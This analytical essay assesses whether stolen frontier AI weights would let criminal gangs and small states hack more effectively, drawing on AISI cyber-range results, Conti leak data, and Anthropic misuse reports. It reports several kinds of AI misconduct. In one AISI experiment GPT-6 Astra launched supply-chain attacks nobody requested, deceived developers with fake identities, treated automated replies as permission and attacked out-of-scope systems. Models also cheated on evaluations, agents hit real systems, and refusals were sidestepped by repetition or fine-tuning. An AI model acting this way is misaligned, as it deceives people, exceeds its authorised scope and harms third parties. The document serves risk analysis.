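On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range than The Last Ones. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

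Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated company has three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and machines, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual computers. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the simulation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review its design. AISI planted a route to the goal in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy. The model started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

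Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
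| Median time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. RAND's OC2 attacker is a single professional with a budget of $10,000, which would pay for about 59 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

The models formed hypotheses about the services they faced, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI found as striking as their scores. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the models "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help". The change from no successes to no failures between one generation of a company's models and the next is also a problem for a trigger that depends on tests, because a developer that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on this range would have seen no partial success to warn it.

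Zero Energy was well designed, but calling it "hardened" needs some qualification. It had only automated protection, with no security team to investigate alerts or remove the intruder. Its Windows machines lacked updates from September 2026 onward, so any flaw fixed since then was still open. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored login credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. That protection may have mattered, since the model's task was to recover an administrator's credential.

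A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, because they could reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no login, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who has already got through the perimeter. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

The network also had no cloud services, no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often rely on, and some of these differences made it harder to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks. Haigh also cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization,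 or that a model could evade a capable security team.

### Hardened software

Breaking into a network usually means getting past third-party software, such as a browser or an operating system. The makers of the most widely used products spend heavily on securing them, and a model can be tested against those products directly.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular worked with OpenAI and gave the model 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the solutions used zero-days, including one in a widely deployed database system that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

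| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty grades are rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The zeros in the last row are clearer. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one example, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. Against an ordinary browser, the attack would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

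OpenAI says that Astra managed this too. *Path to Astra* describes one complete chain that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath, and another that took an ordinary user to full control of a hardened operating system. These chains were part of OpenAI's case for rating Astra Critical. The two accounts may be compatible, because a company testing its own model can spend far more effort on a few targets than an outside firm can spend on 226. But OpenAI's claim is stronger, and outsiders can't yet check it.

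Neither result is about an intrusion, since the victim would still have to open the malicious file and fail to notice what followed.

### An attack that nobody requested

In an experiment published in September 2026, AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment and looked for attacks outside the scope of its task. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, and the simulation involved no live systems.

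Astra created false identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

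This is mainly evidence about the model's conduct. A thief would tell a stolen model to attack, so how often it attacks unasked matters little to the first premise. A run without an attack might also mean either that the model was unable to attack or only that it was not inclined to. Unlike the ranges, the experiment required Astra to get past people as well as machines, but the people were simulated, and real developers might be more suspicious. AISI named a related problem as the main limitation, that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

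### What the scores leave out

AISI ran all these tests with safeguards reduced or disabled, which seriously limits what they show about the danger of a public chatbot. OpenAI raised this objection about Zero Energy, replying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The objection mostly doesn't apply to weight theft, because a stolen copy would also run without those protections.

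Success rates over repeated attempts are harder to apply to real attacks, because each run in a cyber range starts on a fresh copy of the network, with no trace of earlier failures. If a model finishes 30 percent of its runs and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. A real victim might detect the first failure and close the gap, which would make the other four attempts useless. A gang with a thousand similar clinics to choose from can accept a 30 percent success rate, because about 300 of the attacks would work, but that rate is too low for an intelligence service that wants to break into one particular ministry and may get only one attempt.

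Hardly anyone has measured stealth. In March 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC noted that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The best public model got through more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 for a full attempt, but none completed it. Those models predate Mythos Preview and Astra, so the finding may be out of date. Irregular's short tests of evasion give it some support, though. Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, while Astra improved a great deal on nearly everything else. Irregular's suite has only 22 challenges across three skills, so the comparison rests on little data. The longest median run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days, and no published test covers the months that a spy might want to spend inside a network.

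Cheating makes models look more capable in tests than they are. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and a model that reaches its goal through a fault in the test has not necessarily beaten the target. The tests also understate what models can do, because AISI limits the tokens a model can use. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on The Last Ones. AISI also uses simple scaffolds in its time-horizon tests, and a human steering the agent could probably get better results.

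AISI used to give its agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, but in a small number of runs agents used it against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluations in October with tighter controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so the models couldn't look up documentation or download tools. AISI calls the Zero Energy scores "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair for the network AISI built, but the same models might do worse on a network with a security team.

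### The forecast for 2028 to 2030

Before the results of spring 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that proposed the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", guessed that such systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It extrapolated from a doubling time of 7 months for software tasks and AISI's early figure of 8 months for cyber tasks, and called the method naive.

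Both rates now look too slow. At 8 months per doubling, the beginning of 2028 was three doublings away from the start of 2026, and the end of 2030 was seven and a half. At 4.7 months per doubling, the same progress would arrive between March 2027 and the end of 2028. AISI's expectations for the Zero Energy range were also too cautious.

This calculation is a reason to distrust the later dates, but it doesn't establish the earlier ones. The think tank's definition requires abilities that time horizons don't measure. The agent has to set up and maintain its own servers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and chips, and avoid being shut down. Evasion has the least evidence of progress, so a forecast based on technical skill alone would be too early if staying hidden turns out to be the slowest part.

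The first premise doesn't depend on most of these abilities, because a group that steals a model can rent the servers and pay the bills itself.

### The first premise, target by target

| Target | Best evidence | Can a model do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Small, poorly defended network, with access already gained | The strongest models finish The Last Ones six or seven times in ten | Yes |
| Poorly defended network, from outside | Accidental break-ins at real organizations | Probably, at an unknown rate |
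| Well-configured network with automated protection only | All 23 completed Astra runs on Zero Energy | Yes in simulation, with a head start |
| Industrial systems behind an undefended office network | 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower | Sometimes |
| Hardened network with an active security team | No published range result | Unproven |
| Months of undetected access | No published test, and little progress on evasion | Unproven |

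The first premise holds for the kinds of networks that many hospitals, local governments and smaller companies run. Whether it holds for a fully hardened target is still an open question, and Zero Energy has narrowed that question mostly to whether a model can cope with defenders who notice it and respond.

This split affects which thefts the argument gives a reason to guard against. Someone who wants to extort money from many weak victims could already use a stolen copy of Astra with little skilled help. Based on the published evidence, a state that wants to stay inside a rival defense ministry's network for a year would still need its own operators, with the model assisting them.

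## Where skilled labor limits criminal groups and smaller states

A model that can take over a poorly defended network by itself is useful to a thief only if the thief lacks the people to do the same work. Suppose a criminal gang gained ten competent hackers. If it would then break into more organizations, or into better defended ones, a shortage of skilled labor was limiting it, and a stolen model could make up for that shortage. If the gang already has more victims than it can collect money from, or if its government would punish it for attacking more, neither the hackers nor the model would help it much.

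Outsiders can seldom run this test, because criminals and spies keep their staffing secret. Two partial exceptions are the leaks that exposed the Conti ransomware group in 2022 and i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, in 2024.

### Conti's payroll

The criminal group Conti encrypted its victims' files and demanded money for the key. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the group's internal chat logs. For *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) read more than 168,000 messages, sent from 463 accounts over about 20 months, and traced payments through the Bitcoin addresses in them.

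The group had managers, programmers, system administrators and recruiters. One manager, known as "mango", reported to the group's leader on his teams and their monthly pay.

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
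| New team (one person yet to start) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| All | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

These teams were only part of Conti, and individual amounts varied widely around the averages. The researchers linked about $1.2 million to one senior manager. Even so, Conti could hire reverse engineers, who work out how a program functions without its source code, for less than $1,500 a month. General technical skill can't have been a serious obstacle at that price.

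The people who carried out the break-ins had a much better deal. Like many ransomware groups, Conti leased its malware to affiliates, who broke into networks, ran the malware and often negotiated with the victim. In 17 cases, Gray and colleagues could see a ransom being split as soon as it arrived. Conti kept between 5 and 40 percent, most often 20 percent, and the affiliate got the rest. Part of the affiliate's share pays for risk, since an affiliate can work for weeks and earn nothing. But a group that routinely gives up four-fifths of a ransom probably can't easily replace the person who earned it.

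Conti was also short of willing people. It recruited through ordinary Russian job sites and universities, and its recruiters gave vague or false answers about the work. Some employees didn't know their employer's name and wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency. Conti would not have needed to deceive them if enough capable people had applied knowing what the work was. Recruits could also leak the group's secrets. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate published Conti's training materials and the addresses of some of its servers, six months before the larger leak. A stolen model with its refusals removed would do the work without having to be deceived, and it could not quit and leak the group's files.

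Payroll was a heavy cost for the core group, too. Salaries made up 70 percent of the $31.2 million in expenses that the researchers identified. They also identified $77.9 million in ransoms, but affiliates took a share of that. If Conti kept 20 percent, its own income was about $15.6 million, half of the identified expenses. The list of ransoms is probably incomplete. Chainalysis, a firm that tracks cryptocurrency, put Conti's proceeds at $180 million for 2021 alone, and 20 percent of that is $36 million. Even with the higher income, replacing much of the salaried staff with a model would have raised the core group's profits considerably.

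### Seventeen victims and one operator

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortion campaign in which one criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model write and run programs, against at least 17 organizations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, a checklist for each new network and a cover story about authorized security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped to collect passwords and gain higher privileges during live break-ins, and rewrote tools that antivirus software had caught. It also chose which data to take. The operator threatened to publish the stolen files and did not encrypt anything. Claude Code read the victims'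 financial records, suggested what each could pay and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic does not mention any payments, so the campaign's earnings are unknown.

Anthropic concluded that a single operator can now match a whole criminal team. That is plausible for labor, because five people with the right skills would have cost about $9,000 a month at the pay rates in Mango's report, and a solo operator avoids that expense. But the instruction file suggests that this operator knew how intrusions work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, made the same qualification in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He said that "a sophisticated actor" can now do alone what used to take several such people.

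Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

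Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, and it says it picked its most notable cases rather than typical ones. It judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it did not base this on a measured comparison. In most of the operations, people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The cases do establish that small groups and lone criminals are now running campaigns against many victims at once and choosing to hand the technical work to a model.

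### The labor in each stage

A model helps an attacker most at the stages where skilled work is slow. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to identify those stages in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They chose thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onward, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, the theft of customer data from the retailer Target, and Conti's attack on Ireland's health service. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days a colleague of average skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The team called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total effort.

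| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Building the malicious software | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Delivering it | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Installing a foothold | 2 of 13 | 3% |
| Controlling it from outside | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Acting on the goal | 5 of 13 | 18% |

Only one or two experts made the first estimates for each attack, and the attacks in the sample were all disasters. Ordinary criminals reuse software that others have built, so the second row overstates how much work they do. The scheme also leaves out the work of getting paid, because it ends when the attackers reach their goal inside the network.

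The shares do show how little an attacker gains when a model speeds up only some phases. If a model did all the studying and building, it would remove about 55 percent of the effort, and the same people could run a little more than twice as many attacks. If it did everything except the last phase, they could run almost six times as many.

#### Finding targets

A gang that wants money from anybody vulnerable has many targets. Scanning the internet for unpatched machines was easy long before language models, and Claude Code made it easier. Sorting the results takes more work, because somebody has to find out which of a thousand weak networks belong to organizations with money. Mango's four-person intelligence team could research only a limited number of companies in a month, while a model can read the financial accounts of every company on the list.

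An intelligence service that has chosen to spy on a particular ministry has to learn who works there, what software they use and whom they trust. This takes skill and patience, and most of the work is reading, which models do well.

#### Getting in

A gang that lacks the skill to break into a company can buy access from initial access brokers, criminals who break in and sell the access to others. The ransomware gang Conti also advertised for outsiders with existing access, including people who already controlled hijacked computers inside American companies, and for people who could write convincing phishing emails to specific individuals.

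Brokers mostly sell access to whatever they happened to break into. A group that wants to attack a particular well-run company may find no access for sale and have to find a weakness itself, which few people can do. The shortage of skilled labor at this step therefore limits selective attackers much more than others.

#### Moving through the network

Once inside a network, an attacker has to get from one ordinary computer to the machines that control the rest. Affiliates did this work for Conti and earned the largest share of the ransom. In late 2021 the group openly advertised for "top networkers" who could get past security software and deal with the backups that would otherwise let a victim recover without paying.

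The evidence for a skill shortage is strongest at this stage, which is also the one models do best. The strongest models finish AISI's simulated attack on a small company more than half the time. In one ShinyHunters case, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

#### Staying hidden

Trickbot, a malware operation that overlapped with Conti, employed specialists called crypters to disguise its programs from antivirus software. AI models now do much of this work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's tools and rebuilt the tools until they were no longer detected.

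Hiding from human investigators is a different skill, and models have shown little progress at it. Many criminals don't need it. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk theft in hours, so the victim's security team had little time to notice. A long espionage operation has to stay hidden, so it still needs people.

Using a model does not make an attacker careful either. A ShinyHunters affiliate with a highly automated operation left a server address and passwords exposed, one of them inside a victim's systems.

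#### Extracting value

Most of the limits other than hacking skill arise during extortion. An extortionist must persuade victims to pay, and victims often hire professional negotiators. Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, emphasizes reputation in *Ransom War* (2025), his book on the Conti ransomware gang. Victims pay only if they believe the gang will hand over a working key and keep the stolen files private. A model can write the messages and suggest a price, but an unknown lone operator has no record of keeping promises.

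The criminals then have to turn the money into something they can spend, which requires accounts, identities and middlemen. They must also divide it without cheating each other. The Conti-linked people for whom the US government offered rewards include a negotiator, and the seven people the United States and Britain sanctioned in 2023 include a money launderer.

Spies need analysts who can read stolen material and tell which parts matter, and this long gave them a reason to steal less than they could. A model that sorts hundreds of gigabytes of email partly removes that limit, though the government may still not act on the results.

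### Three gains from cheaper labor

A group that obtains a capable model can carry out more of its usual attacks, carry out the same attacks with fewer people, or carry out attacks that were previously beyond it. Only the third increases the danger to any single victim, and it is usually what people have in mind when they worry about a gang getting hold of a stolen model.

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's team distinguished throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at larger scale, from capability uplift, which lets them do things they otherwise couldn't. It judged that AI mainly provided throughput uplift, based on tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model solved 11 of 50 challenges and only one of the 12 hard ones, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

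Britain's NCSC reached a similar view in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It expected AI to make attacks more frequent and intense by making parts of an intrusion more efficient, but thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Models working alone have since compromised simulated networks, including Zero Energy. Real campaigns have been closer to the forecast, with people directing models that do most of the technical work.

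Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) went further and quantified the gains in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team, led from SaferAI, built nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The team then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had unrestricted access to AI of a given ability, which is roughly the position of someone with stolen weights.

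With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine risk models, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. The team found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. In some models most of the increase came from more attackers, and in others from better odds of success or larger losses. More attempts per attacker was never the main cause, and the reasons given included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

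To look for the third gain, the team compared ransomware attacks on small and large firms by groups at OC3, RAND's grade for capable criminals. With better AI, more attackers went after small firms and succeeded much more often. The number attacking large firms hardly changed, and their successes rose only modestly. A similar comparison for infrastructure sabotage by OC4 groups gave a mixed result. More attackers went after large facilities, but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones.

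These results are weaker than their precision suggests, and Murray and colleagues call them illustrative. Nine human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, a language model simulated five experts and one person checked its answers. Where both groups gave estimates, the humans predicted a much larger increase in damage, in places more than ten times larger. The finding that criminals don't move up to large firms therefore comes from the language model, which was the more cautious estimator in that comparison. The finding is also partly an artifact, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline data had, which lowered the averages.

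The criminals that Anthropic caught mostly used AI to exploit known kinds of weakness, such as unpatched machines, exposed passwords and stolen tokens, faster and against more victims. There is good evidence that AI enables more attacks and smaller teams, but little evidence that it has gotten a criminal group past defenses the group could not have beaten even with hired help. Tests on simulated networks suggest that the strongest models could now do this.

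### The objection from payment and policing

A skeptic could accept all this and still deny that skilled labor limits criminal groups. Ransomware needs a victim who pays, a way to keep the money and a government that doesn't interfere. If those are the real limits, a gang with a thousand AI hackers would earn about as much as it does now.

Conti's records support parts of this. More than 90 percent of the ransoms that Gray and colleagues identified for Conti and its predecessor Ryuk came through two sources, the American cryptocurrency exchange Gemini and a cluster of addresses that may belong to a trading desk. Authorities could watch or block such narrow channels. Political pressure mattered too. After the Colonial Pipeline attack in May 2021, President Biden threatened action against ransomware networks, and three large criminal forums banned ransomware advertising. Other gangs announced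 that they would avoid hospitals and schools, but such rules were unreliable. Conti had a rule against attacking healthcare and still attacked Ireland's health service.

Other evidence counts against the idea that difficulty laundering money limited Conti. Its members sent $4.3 million from the leaked addresses to Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, both of which check their customers' identities. People who found it hard to launder money would have been more careful. Governments could have limited Conti by restricting its payment channels, but they had not done so very effectively while it was operating.

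Saving hacking labor can also raise each gang member's income even if the gang can't collect more ransoms, which the objection misses by treating hacking and payment as separate limits. In a hypothetical gang of twelve, ten hackers carry out 24 attacks a year, and two people who handle victims and money could manage at most 30. If a model triples each hacker's output, the ten could carry out 72 attacks, but the gang could profit from only 30, so its income would rise by at most a quarter. If the gang instead kept to 24 attacks, it would need only four hackers. Six people would then share what twelve shared before, and each would earn twice as much. Even on the skeptic's assumptions, the gang has a strong reason to want the model, and the result is smaller gangs rather than more ransomware.

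Smaller gangs are harder to police. Conti came under pressure through its people. Governments named its managers and offered up to $10 million for information, and a disgruntled affiliate published its training materials. Gray and colleagues recommend targeting the leaders who recruit, train and pay the rest. If a stolen model lets the gang of twelve operate with six people, it has half as many people to recruit and half as many who could inform on it. The six hackers it no longer needs could start their own gangs, each with its own collectors, so the limit on collection may not hold across all gangs.

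Attacks also do damage whether or not victims pay, as when a hospital loses its records system and has to turn patients away. A gang whose attacks cost very little can keep operating even if many victims refuse to pay. Attackers who want to disrupt rather than earn money, such as politically motivated hackers, don't depend on payment.

The objection is therefore right that a large gain in hacking would not bring an equally large gain in ransom income, but it doesn't show that criminals have all the skilled labor they could use.

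### States with money and few hackers

The i-Soon leak suggests that the largest states are not short of people who can hack for espionage or sabotage. In February 2024 someone published internal files and chats from i-Soon, a company that hacked for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. Employees complained in the chats about low pay, and managers worried about winning contracts, which points to a shortage of customers rather than hackers. In a 2025 indictment, American prosecutors said that i-Soon had sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 different bureaus of China's security and police ministries, and had charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A government that can buy break-ins from competing firms would use a model to save money or move faster, but could do most of the same things without one.

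In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets asks why so many governments have set up military cyber commands but so few have carried out notable operations. He divides what they need into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization, and argues that people matter most. These people include developers and operators, but also administrators, analysts, linguists, lawyers and planners who can connect an intrusion to the government's goals. A cyber force also needs an organization that gets them to work together and a legal and political process that lets them act.

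His account both supports and limits the second premise. A stolen model could do much of the operators' and developers' work, translate documents and keep servers running. It would not give a small state a chain of command, a clear purpose or a minister prepared to accept the consequences of being caught. It would therefore greatly help a government that has trained forty competent people but loses them to better-paid private jobs, and do little for one whose generals and spy chiefs have never agreed on what their cyber force is for.

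Small states can also buy some of this ability from commercial spyware vendors. A government that only wants to read the messages on a dissident's phone may not need its own hackers or a stolen model. For operations that no vendor will sell, such as a long campaign against a neighbor's ministries or sabotage of its power grid, it would need skilled hackers or a stolen model and the chips to run it. These tasks are harder than those criminals now give to AI, and they often require months of undetected access.

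## What it takes to run a stolen model

A gang or small state that obtained a leading model's weights would still need chips with enough memory to hold them, software to run the model, a scaffold that turns the model's text into commands, and people who can keep all of this running. Chips are the most expensive item, and they also determine how many copies of the model can run at once.

### Fitting the model into memory

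The developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released this open-weight model in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot distributes the weights in a compressed format that stores most of these numbers in about half a byte each. The compressed weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, a company that rents out AI chips.

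K3 has 896 "experts" but uses only 16 of them for each token. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the active part at 104 billion parameters, less than 4 percent of the total. Using so few experts at a time greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the others, and loading them from disk would be far too slow. A thief would therefore have to buy or rent chips mainly for their memory.

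vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for running the model with the free vLLM software, lists at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or eight comparable chips from AMD. Eight GB300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them. After loading the weights, they have roughly 740 gigabytes left for working memory, which stores what each running copy has read so far.

Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more, and vLLM recommends several servers for production traffic. These recommendations suit a public service with thousands of customers using it at once. A thief can run a few dozen agents on one server.

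If each agent needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, that server has room for about 70. The chips also have to produce text fast enough for all of them, so 40 is a safer assumption. At 40 per server, the 100 copies in the earlier comparison of a small and a large hacking group would need three servers, or 24 chips.

A stolen model could be larger than K3. A model with 10 trillion parameters in the same format would take up at least 5 terabytes and would also need three servers just to run. The stolen file might not be compressed. At two bytes per parameter, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, though a competent engineer could compress it, usually with some loss of quality.

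### Renting, buying and stealing chips

If renting a chip of this class costs $5 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $40 an hour, or $28,800 for a 30-day month. Smaller models are much cheaper to run. Thunder Compute, another rental company, offers Moonshot's K2.6 and K2.7 models on older chips from $1.09 an hour. That is presumably the price of one chip, and a model with a trillion parameters would need about ten, so running it would cost about $11 an hour.

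Buying the chips is a much larger commitment. In *System requirements?*, a discussion on K3's download page, a user estimated that the model needs at least 35 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which would cost $875,000 to $1.4 million. The estimate appears to assume one byte per parameter. In the compressed format, 24 H100s would be enough, costing $600,000 to $960,000 at the same prices. Thunder Compute notes that H100s have to convert the compressed numbers while they run, which slows them down. The buyer also has to pay for servers, networking, electricity and cooling.

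For a criminal, renting chips without being noticed may be the harder problem. Large cloud companies check customers' identities, limit what new accounts can use and look for suspicious activity. Smaller marketplaces accept cryptocurrency and check customers less closely, but they have far fewer chips. Criminals also use stolen cloud accounts, as they have long done to mine cryptocurrency. But a sudden jump in the use of expensive chips is easy to spot, and the provider can close the account at once. Each time that happened, the thief would have to copy the model to a new server, which takes about three and a half hours for 1.56 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection.

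Renting machines also puts the stolen weights in the provider's building, where the provider or the police could find them. An attacker who owns the chips avoids this risk but has a physical site that police can raid. The model can run on the attacker's server, far from the victim, and send commands through a small program inside the victim's network.

### What else the thief needs

Open-weight developers want people to run their models, so they publish instructions and help adapt free software such as vLLM. For example, vLLM provides a special version of its software for K3, which has an unusual internal design. Nobody provides such support for a closed model. The thief would have to work out the design from the weights, or steal the developer's code and the tokenizer, the table that converts text into the numbers the model takes as input.

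The tokenizer and the code that runs the model are tiny compared with the weights, and more employees probably have access to them. A spy who can take the weights can probably take these files too. A thief with only the weights would need an unknown amount of engineering time to get the model running. Even with the developer's code, the thief's engineers may have to adapt it to different chips.

The scaffold is a smaller obstacle. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used a simple loop, built with AISI's free testing software Inspect, in which the model reasons, issues a command, reads the result and continues. When an agent's history grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. The researchers kept these methods simple to show how much a basic setup could achieve. AISI collected its cyber results under a very similar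 procedure, so an attacker with ordinary programming skills could rebuild much of the setup behind those results.

A thief may also have to fine-tune the model to stop it from refusing requests. In tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Chinese open-weight models hardly needed this. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough. A closed model's refusals may be harder to get around, and fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by training a small add-on file and leaving the original weights unchanged.

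### What one successful attack costs

According to AISI, one 100-million-token attempt at its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Comparing these figures with the cost of human labor requires the cost per success, which AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

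That calculation fails for a full attack on The Last Ones because AISI's accounts of these tests record no finished run by any of the four models. GLM-5.2, for example, averaged 11 of the 32 steps. Without a success, the $85 cost of an attempt cannot be converted into a cost per success.

K3, an open-weight model, finished once in ten attempts in the joint British and American assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). The assessment does not give the cost of a run. If a run cost between GLM-5.2's $46 and Opus's $85, the one success cost $460 to $850, counting all ten attempts. This estimate is very rough, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

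Conti paid its staff an average of $1,806 a month, according to leaked records. Assuming a 160-hour month, the 20 hours a human expert would need would cost about $226 at that rate. A legitimate security consultant charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000. By this estimate, K3 costs less than the consultant but more than Conti's salaried staff.

But Conti's salaries are a poor guide to the price of a break-in, because affiliates did that work and usually kept about 80 percent of the ransom, or $60,000 of a $75,000 payment. A gang that could replace the affiliate with a model would save nearly all of that $60,000, whether running the model cost $200 or $2,000.

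GPT-6.2 Astra is a better example of what a thief would want. It succeeded in every run on the much harder Zero Energy range, so each success cost about $168, the cost of a single run.

#### Why the thief pays a different price

These are customer prices, and a thief's costs would be different. A developer's price can include profit and part of the cost of training, or it can be set low to attract customers. The Opus price is 71 times the DeepSeek price, and hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap. AISI also warns that the real computing costs may differ because it used advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers.

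The main difference is that a provider splits each server among many customers, while a thief pays for the whole server even when most of it is idle. The table assumes the $40-an-hour server, 15-hour runs (close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy) and K3's success rate of one in ten.

| Agents running at once | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $6,000 |
| 10 | $60 | $600 |
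| 40 | $15 | $150 |

Running a stolen model is therefore cheap for an attacker with dozens of targets and expensive for one with a single target. If the model finished six times in ten, as the best models do, the cost in the last row would fall from $150 to $25. That saving is too small to justify a difficult theft. A model would be worth stealing because it succeeds on the first attempt or against networks that cheaper models can't handle.

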